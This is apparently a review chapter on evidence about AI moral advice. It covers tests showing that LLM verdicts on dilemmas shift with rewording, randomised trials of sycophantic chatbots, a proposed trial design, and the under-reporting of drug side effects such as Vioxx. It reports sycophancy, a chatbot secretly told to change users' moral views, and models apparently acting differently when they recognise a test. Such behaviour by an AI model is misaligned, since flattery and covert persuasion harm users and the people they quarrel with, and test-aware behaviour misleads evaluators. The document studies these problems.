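*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The study used 2,939 dilemmas posted between January and March 2025 on the same forum that Russo and colleagues used. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each judged every dilemma. A model could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

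A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote 11 new versions of every dilemma. Three made surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, by retelling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang. Six added a brief attempt at persuasion, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. The models made 129,156 judgments in total. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each model's verdict on each new version with its most frequent verdict in three runs of the original.

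They also changed the format of the test. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict first, then explained it. In other formats, it explained first, received the same instructions in a system prompt (the part of the input that developers normally write), or received the story with no instructions.

| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion | 10.8% |
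| Point of view, both versions | 24.3% |
| First person without the forum's slang | 21.3% |
| Third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 55.0% |

Some of this variation is noise. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original dilemmas three times, the three verdicts did not all match in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. On average, surface edits changed verdicts no more often than rerunning the dilemmas did, although they changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, nearly twice its noise level. Shifting the point of view changed verdicts at rates well above the noise for all four models.

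The figures for the test formats in the table come from 100 unmodified stories. Across 1,200 texts, including the rewritten versions, verdicts in different structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. Two laboratories using different structured formats could therefore give the same model the same stories, ask for the same kinds of verdict, and get different results for about a third of them.

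The 55% figure for stories without instructions is less certain because the models replied with ordinary advice, which another model had to sort into the five verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of these replies, they agreed on only 66.1%, though they agreed on 88.7% when they only had to decide whether the model blamed the narrator. Even so, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases in the standard format and in only 9.2% without instructions. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely tell it to choose from a list of verdicts, so a developer who used the standard format to check whether a model flatters its users would have seen much harsher verdicts than those users would get.

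A small change in wording can change whom a model blames. In one example, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her very anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him, so users who sound sure of themselves do not always get a more flattering answer.

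A changed verdict is not always a mistake. A narrator who admits to having behaved this way before has supplied new evidence, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a careful retelling can alter how deliberate an action seems. This caveat applies more to the persuasion results than to the others, since asking for the explanation before the verdict, for example, changes nothing about the quarrel itself.

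Verdicts that blamed the other person, which the narrator would most welcome, were the most stable. They changed 8.9% of the time, compared with 54% for verdicts that blamed no one.

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested a smaller change, the word "not". They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields such as medicine, finance and the law. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal in one of four wordings:

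- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Elkins and Chun asked for 30 answers to each wording of each dilemma, 26,880 in all. They counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. A consistent model would endorse the robbery equally often under the first two wordings. The last two wordings also change the emphasis and add a condition, so any difference in those results has more than one possible cause.

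| Models | "Should" | "Should not" | "Should not … if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 77% | 100% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% | 57% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% | 44% |

The small models agreed with about a quarter of the proposals whether the wording was "should" or "should not", as if the word "not" were missing. The scoring counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement, so their higher endorsement of robbery under that wording does not show that they favored it more. For the robbery, the US commercial models' endorsement also rose, from 40% to 98%.

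Elkins and Chun then checked the scoring by having two people read 198 of the answers. Of the 102 answers scored as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed the action. After this correction, the endorsement rate across all the models was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the last wording. The answers still changed with the wording, but much less than in the first table of results.

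When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in this check, it matched the human labels on 81% of them, but it never used the categories for an uncertain answer or a refusal. It labeled every such answer as support or opposition. A grader like this would hide answers that say "it depends", which is often the best answer when giving moral advice.

Repeated runs of the same dilemma can't simply be counted as independent tests. In this study, each model gave 420 answers to each wording. If all 420 had been acceptable, the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 0.7%. But if a model always answers a given dilemma the same way, it has been tested only 14 times, once per dilemma, and the exact formula puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 19%. Elkins and Chun allowed for this by resampling whole dilemmas, so their margins of error are wide. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest gap in endorsement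 between any two wordings was 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 to 67.

This test differs somewhat from a real conversation. The models had to agree or disagree before giving any reasons, whereas a user who asks about cutting off a brother would normally get several paragraphs that consider both answers. Also, few people would naturally say that a man should not save his daughter if it means robbing a store. The study shows that testing with only one wording can produce a misleading score, but not how often a real user would get opposite advice.

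### Whether newer models are steadier

Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest models in Elkins and Chun's study are from late 2025. Comparable results do not seem to exist yet for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The evidence on the trend is mixed. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or changed the hostages to "your family". To reduce the influence of wording, they asked each question in three forms and with the options in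 both orders.

Most of these additions made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The effect was smaller in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic than in their older ones, but larger in newer open models from Meta and DeepSeek. Models that followed the rules strictly in the plain version shifted about as much as the others. A tester therefore can't use a good score on the plain version to predict how much a model will shift when the story becomes personal.

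People are also more willing to break the rule when the victims are close relatives. When Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, this change raised their willingness by about 12 points. Many people think they owe their family more than strangers, so a model that ignored the difference would not obviously be better. Testing is difficult because the chance of a particular verdict depends on details that real users supply but test authors may leave out.

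Letting a model reason at length before it answers has helped in some tests but not in others. In Elkins and Chun's study, the largest gap between wordings was 20 points for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 47 for the non-reasoning version. Sauter and Schirmer found that reasoning made little difference. The four reasoning models that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the test format changed. Reasoning may help a model take the word "not" into account without helping it decide a close moral question.

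A clean test result is also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Recent models increasingly show signs of doing this, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### Common failures, caught early

Testing before release is still worthwhile. The methoxyflurane researchers allowed two years to recruit 1,250 patients, whereas two researchers in Berkeley collected over 129,000 moral judgments using free computing credits. At that scale, a developer can test every dilemma in several voices, wordings and formats, and report the worst result along with the average.

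Tests are also repeatable, so a developer can give many models the same prompts. Anthropic did this with 10 models using Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the user and others grade the conversation. After the company rewrote its less plausible scenarios, the models showed fewer signs of recognising that they were being tested.

Tests mainly catch failures that happen often. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent example. SecureBio, an outside group, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and reported its first findings four days later. With the model's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test, and released the model on November 17. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused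 throughout, so users might never have encountered the fault, but the test allowed OpenAI to fix a weakness in one layer of protection before release.

The same approach should work for common faults in moral advice. If a new version told one user in five to cut off a relative without asking any questions first, testers would almost certainly notice within a few dozen realistic conversations, but only if they checked for it. OpenAI, for example, released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after tests that did not measure sycophancy.

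## What randomised trials of AI advice have found

Tests before release can measure how often a model gives a certain kind of advice, but not how often people act on it. Laboratory tests likewise can't fully show how a drug will affect patients, so researchers run randomised trials. They assign patients by chance to the drug or a comparison treatment, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck, and then follow both groups. Since 2022, several teams have run similar trials of AI advice, mostly about quarrels, relationships and other personal problems.

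### Advice that changes moral judgments

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Some of its answers were in favour of the sacrifice and others were against it. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers, followed by one of two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge onto the track.

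In both dilemmas, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice found it more acceptable than people who had read an argument against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor" made almost no difference. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

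Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards name both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this exclusion, but it weakens the randomisation. People who skimmed the advice were unlikely to be swayed by it or to be included in the analysis, so the effect on everyone who saw it was probably smaller than the reported effect.

Later experiments suggest that the quality of the argument has little effect on whether people accept the advice. In *Justification optional*, a follow-up with 1,269 people, participants accepted advice without reasons as readily as advice with them. Landes and colleagues found the same for everyday dilemmas, although obviously absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

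The change can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot fell only from 5.6 to 5.4. However, the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the neutral ratings are a weak check on it because they started near the middle.

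### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Most chatbots have no instructions to change anyone's moral views, and they are more likely to agree with the views a user already has. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans did.

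The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from the moral-dilemma forum that Russo and colleagues studied. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero, while the models' rate was 51%. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by the number of prompts, gives 49 points. These rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which left only 885 of the median model's 3,027 answers to the general requests.

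Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves as the user in a dilemma where other people had judged that user to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the user's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that took one of these two approaches. The table gives the effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

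| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Intention to consult the adviser again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

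The live chat was closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. A half-point drop is about a 10% reduction in willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery.

People rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the AI more, which is consistent with users' approval ratings in real conversations. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the adviser was an AI changed the effect on their judgment.

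These experiments had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues left it out because people often read neutral answers as approval. The half-point difference could therefore mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to think they owed no apology.

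The published criticism concerned the comparison with humans. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Meng accepted that the experiments had established a causal link but raised questions about method. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), a post on the blog Simanaitis Says, quotes the main objection, that strangers' comments may not reflect real social life because "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically". For example, a user's best friend might also say that the brother was to blame.

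Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They got similar results with paid online raters, but left open whether close friends would differ more or less from the models. Meng's objection affects the 49% figure much more than the three experiments, because the experiments compared one AI answer with another.

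### Following the advice for weeks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial with a longer follow-up. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population. Eight of the nine groups spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. These groups differed in whether the model was told to be cautious, whether it was told to give concrete advice, and whether it had access to personal information. The ninth group discussed a hobby. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

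By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Access to personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not much more careful when more was at stake, and over 60% followed advice that a grader had classed as high-stakes.

In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice. The 16-point gap between the groups doesn't measure how much the advice changed people's behaviour, because the hobby group got advice about a different subject. Someone who was going to ring their sister anyway would also count as having followed advice to ring her.

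Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into one measure of well-being. Relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group immediately after the conversation (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At follow-up the difference was 0.02, and the interval included zero. Talking about a hobby seems to have briefly cheered people up, but neither kind of conversation had a lasting advantage.

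To protect participants, the researchers also had a grader check each of GPT-4o's replies, and the system replaced any that the grader classed as harmful. A later review found that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 people would have seen at least one without the filter. The grader had learned from the ratings of clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, who often disagreed about which advice was harmful (kappa 0.11 to 0.35). The team removed the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples before training, so the grader may be least reliable on advice that experts disagree about.

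### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as harmful, while Luettgau and colleagues found no sign of widespread harm. The results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Someone who decides that a quarrel was entirely their brother's fault may feel fine, so a well-being questionnaire would miss the damage to the relationship. It would also miss any effect on the brother, who is not surveyed.

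The comparisons differed too. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, which should produce a large contrast. Luettgau and colleagues compared ordinary, filtered advice on many subjects with a pleasant chat, so even a strong effect of flattery on family quarrels could have disappeared in the average. Timing may also have contributed, since Cheng's team measured intentions within minutes and Luettgau's measured well-being after weeks. A half-point drop in willingness to apologise might fade by the next morning, or it might keep siblings from speaking again.

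A third trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), tested some of these explanations. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People felt better after talking to the flattering version than after talking to the other two, but the three versions did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. Over the three weeks, people with the flattering version reported less satisfaction with their social lives than people with the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others.

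This was a secondary result. Of the four main outcomes, only one clearly changed. People's preference for friends and family over the AI as advisers was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering AI. Flattery had no clear effect on how well people felt others understood them, on their intellectual humility or on how they rated themselves against the average person.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,099 people that included the neutral group missing from the *Science* experiments. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a flattering AI did not blame the other person more than people who had talked to a neutral one, and they were just as able to see the other side. Some of the effect in the *Science* experiments may therefore have come from the criticism. However, the experiments used different measures, and someone can see the other person's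 point of view and still refuse to contact them.

### Repeated use, rare harm and the other person

Three weeks is short compared with the years over which people may consult a chatbot, and there are signs that attitudes change with use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships every day for five days. Over that time, participants became more willing to take its advice. Two of the three groups also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice; the exception was the group whose AI had a profile of each user from a questionnaire. Because every group used an AI, the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions twice.

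Averages are a bigger problem when looking for harm. In the British trial, 6 to 8% of people in every group had noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression by the follow-up. If the nine groups were equal in size, about 240 people in the hobby group and 1,950 in the other eight combined completed the follow-up. With a rate of 7% in both, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so the trial might not have detected it if the advice had made three more people in every hundred worse. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that a single conversation with a member of the general public differs greatly from the long exchanges with distressed users that have caused most alarm.

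None of these trials collected an account of what happened from the other person in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues came closest with the letters, but letters written for researchers are weak evidence that anyone made peace.

The results also come from particular model versions. The British trial and Ibrahim and colleagues' trial both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that, from one version to the next, ChatGPT's advice on the trolley and bridge dilemmas moved towards sacrificing one person to save five. A model's instructions can matter too. Akbulut and colleagues gave one group an AI that would remember earlier conversations. On the first day there were none to remember, but this group was already less inclined to take the AI's advice than people using the ordinary version, perhaps because the AI was instructed to personalise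 its answers.

### A trial that follows the quarrel

A better trial would recruit people who are about to consult a chatbot about a quarrel with a relative or friend, and track what happens to the relationship. Because it would be wrong to have a model tell randomly chosen people to abandon their families, researchers would run the released version as usual and step in only when it was about to advise cutting contact. They would then randomly assign the user to see that answer, see one that first asked about the other person's side, or write about the quarrel without getting any advice. Nobody would receive worse advice than the product already gives. Anyone who described violence or threats would get help and stay out of the trial, because a delay in leaving could be dangerous.

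Researchers would check after one, six and twelve months whether the two people were still in contact, whether either had apologised, and whether the user regretted anything. Existing studies show that researchers can measure behaviour as well as intentions, and can follow people for months. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), an experiment on AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty, measured what people did and found that telling them an AI wrote the advice did not remove its influence. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) followed 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress for six months. Access to an AI mental health app improved their mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, with no evidence of harm.

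Before assigning users to groups, researchers would ask them for permission to contact the other person later. An interviewer who did not know which answer the user had seen would then ask that person how the relationship stood and whether any break was a loss or a relief. Many users would refuse permission, probably including those with the worst quarrels, so this part of the trial would provide evidence mainly about milder disputes.

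Such a trial would have to be large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people who cut contact in two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 12% of people cut contact after getting the advice and 10% do so without it, as in the earlier example, n is about 3,800. The researchers should randomise the advice itself, because assigning people to different versions of the system would take many more people. If a new version gave the advice in 30% of conversations and an old one in 5%, most people in both groups would never see it, the difference in estrangements would shrink to half a percentage point, and each group would need about 58,000 people. A trial of ordinary size is also too small to detect rare harms. Detecting a rise from 1 case in 1,000 people to 2 would take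 about 23,500 people per group, roughly ten times as many as the British trial recruited altogether.

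## What voluntary reporting misses in medicine

Because trials miss rare harms, drug regulators also ask doctors and patients to report them. Spontaneous reporting is cheap and covers every medicine on sale, and it helped to reveal the harm caused by the RotaShield vaccine within a year of its release. But most adverse events are never reported to a regulator, and those that are reported are unrepresentative.

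### How much goes unreported

To measure under-reporting (the share of real adverse events that never reach the reporting system), researchers need a fuller count from somewhere else, such as hospital records or interviews with every patient. They then check how many of those events someone reported:

under-reporting = 1 − (events reported ÷ events found by the fuller search)

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that made it possible to calculate the share of adverse reactions that went unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

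The median underreporting rate can't reliably turn a count of reports into a count of events, because the rate varies widely between studies. At the median, 94% of events go unreported, so each report represents about 17 events. At 82%, each represents about six, and at 98%, each represents 50. Ten reports could therefore mean 56 events or 500, and half of the studies found rates outside the range of 82% to 98%.

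The fuller count used to measure under-reporting can also be doubtful. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, studied toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin comes away as if burned. Canada's reporting programme received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000. Burn centres said they had treated 250 cases, so by that count doctors reported 10%. Hospital records listed 4,349 admissions under a diagnostic code that also covers other skin conditions. The researchers estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis, which lowers the share reported to 4%.

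The 4% has become the better-known figure. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite it without mentioning that the 674 is an estimate. That estimate may be too high. Mittmann and colleagues also quote an incidence of 0.4 to 1.3 cases per million people a year. In a country of about 30 million, that would be 72 to 234 cases in six years, fewer than the burn centres alone treated. Even if there had been only 72, doctors would have left about two-thirds unreported.

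Some hospitals report a much larger share of drug reactions. Aung and colleagues describe one in Australia where staff reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. In two other Australian studies, staff reported just under half of the cases of anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction.

### Why doctors and patients stay silent

In 1976 William Inman, a British drug safety specialist, listed the reasons doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions and called them the "seven deadly sins". Researchers have since revised the list and tested it in surveys. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies, mostly of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. The table shows the main attitudes it linked to underreporting.

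| Reason | What it means | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report or how, or believing that only serious reactions count | 56 | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, or forgetting | 55 | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 30 | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
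| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible | 22 | 34% |
| Legal worries | Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 18 | 24% |

The results had hardly changed since the team's previous review in 2009. None of the 65 studies described the people who ignored its survey. Those people are probably also the least likely to fill in a report, so the figure for lethargy may be too low.

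Some of this underreporting is reasonable. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, doctors' reasons for not reporting a reaction included that it was already well known (76%), too trivial (71%) or of uncertain cause (66%). A regulator learns little from another report of dry mouth when the label already lists it. Uncertainty about the cause is a worse reason, because the system exists to collect reports of suspected reactions. The doctors were most likely to report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug (81%), which is what regulators most need to hear about.

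Patients often don't know that they can report a drug reaction. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies, in which between 11% and 73% of patients gave some form of ignorance as a reason for not reporting. Others thought reporting was the doctor's job, or had met a doctor who played the reaction down. In the three studies that found education made a difference, better-educated patients were more likely to report.

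Easier forms reduce underreporting but don't eliminate it. Ribeiro-Vaz, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *How to promote adverse drug reaction reports using information systems*, pooled seven projects and found that the projects roughly doubled the number of reports. In the most successful, a Danish project that completed the report for any doctor who wanted help, the number rose from 30 to 162. But if doctors report 6% of reactions, doubling that rate would still leave 88% unreported. Training also increases reporting, though García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the effect fades.

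### Counts without a denominator

Even if everyone reported side effects, a regulator would still need to know how many people had taken the drug. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022) compares two kinds of eye drops and shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and their colleagues work for the Mexican company that sells both products, so they knew how many doses it had sold. They also had results from two studies in Peru in which staff repeatedly asked patients about side effects, for 60 days with the glaucoma drops and 30 days with the artificial tears.

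| Measure | Glaucoma drops | Artificial tears | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions that people reported to the company | 75 | 26 | 2.9 |
| Reported reactions per 100 million daily doses sold | 38 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Reactions per 10,000 daily doses when staff asked | 64 | 55 | 1.2 |
| Reactions per 100 patients when staff asked | 38 | 17 | 2.3 |

The patients whom staff questioned had nearly the same rate of reactions per dose with the glaucoma drops as with the artificial tears. The raw count is almost three times as high for the glaucoma drops. The rate per patient is also higher, but staff followed those patients for twice as long.

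Contreras-Salinas and colleagues estimate from the number of doses sold that people reported only 0.006% of reactions to the glaucoma drops, or about one in 17,000. The true share is probably higher, because some of the drops sold may still be unused, and a patient who uses them for years may notice the stinging mainly in the first few weeks, when the staff were asking. Eye irritation made up 81% of the reactions that staff found but only 25% of those that people reported. Reactions missing from the label made up 3% of those that staff found and 25% of those that people reported. People seem to have reported the side effects that surprised them more readily than the ones they expected.

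Regulators often have to use a rougher denominator. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* divides the number of reports by the number of people who received at least one outpatient prescription in a year. This count leaves out people who took only hospital or over-the-counter medicines, and it doesn't show whether patients took what they were prescribed.

### Missing details and duplicates

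Many reports lack the details that an investigator needs to judge the cause. Aung and colleagues cite a Brazilian study in which only 4.4% of 999 reports were complete enough for that. In France, 12.7% of 613 reports from general practitioners were well documented, compared with 76% of more than 8,000 reports in Japan. The studies applied different standards, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

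A complete report is also not necessarily useful. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's scoring system, vigiGrade, deducts points for missing information such as the dose or the time between the first dose and the reaction. It deducts nothing if the patient started the drug after the reaction began, so a report can get a good score even when it shows that the drug could not have caused the reaction.

Duplicate reports inflate the count. If a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer all report the same event, it may enter the database three times. Staff look for duplicates by comparing details such as age, sex and dates, so the reports missing the most details are the hardest to match.

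### Heart attacks on Vioxx

Reporting depends on someone suspecting the drug, and few people suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in May 1999. More than 80 million people took it before the company withdrew it in September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

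An early warning came from the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis (*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*). Rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of serious damage to the stomach and gut. But 0.5% of people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). Without a placebo group, nobody could tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and the investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart.

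The FDA had these results in June 2000, and the label began carrying a warning in April 2002. A second trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. In September 2004 it showed that rofecoxib increased the risk of heart attack and stroke after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

The APPROVe trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply this rate by 80 million users and suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events. Their estimate assumes that every user faced the same risk as the trial's patients. In their British data, people who had taken the drug continuously for less than three months had no clear increase in risk, so the true number is probably lower, though it could still be very large.

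The British data also suggest why so few doctors connected these events to rofecoxib. The users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure were 74 years old on average. About 42% had high blood pressure, and most were current or former smokers. Their doctors could explain the event by these risk factors without considering the painkiller.

The harm was easier to see in total admissions. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found 18.5% more hospital stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals while both rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, were on sale. A doctor who usually saw ten such patients a month would have seen about twelve, an increase nobody would notice. The increase disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. These totals can't show whether the extra patients were taking the drugs, but the timing is consistent with the trial results.

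Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's database for heart attacks that reporters suspected rofecoxib had caused, and the earliest report they found dated from the end of 2003. They probably missed some earlier ones, because their search left out the plain term "myocardial infarction" (heart attack). *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that doctors sent most of the reports on rofecoxib before the VIGOR results appeared, and that heart attacks and strokes made up a large proportion of all reports on the drug. Some warnings probably arrived early, but the decision to withdraw the drug was based on trials.

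Medical records could have revealed the risk from rofecoxib earlier. In a network of European databases, Patadia and colleagues found a relative risk of 4.5 by the third quarter of 2000, which later settled at about 2. Their method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users. Moslemzadeh and colleagues checked whether British patients were more likely to be taking rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure than some months earlier. This comparison revealed a link within two years of launch. A more conventional comparison, between patients who had one of these events and similar patients who did not, took three years. The two-year result may be inflated, because use of a new drug tends to grow after launch, so patients are more likely to be taking it in the later period anyway. Both teams also knew in advance which drug and harm to look for.

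### Reports that follow the news

The World Health Organization's database came to hold 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. Patadia and colleagues found that 93% of the reports concerned heart attacks that happened before the drug was withdrawn, but the two largest jumps in reporting came in 2006 and 2008, years after it left the market. They also calculated disproportionality, a measure of how far one harm dominates a drug's reports, which rose from 2.9 at the end of 2004 to 48.5 in 2008. Anyone relying on that measure alone might have thought the drug was becoming more dangerous after people had stopped taking it.

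Lawyers sent many of the reports. According to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, the number from doctors stayed level between the publication of VIGOR and the label warning, while the number from lawyers grew substantially. Lawyers seek out clients who both took the drug and had a heart attack, so their reports can't show whether the two occurred together more often than expected by chance, though the heart attacks may well have been real.

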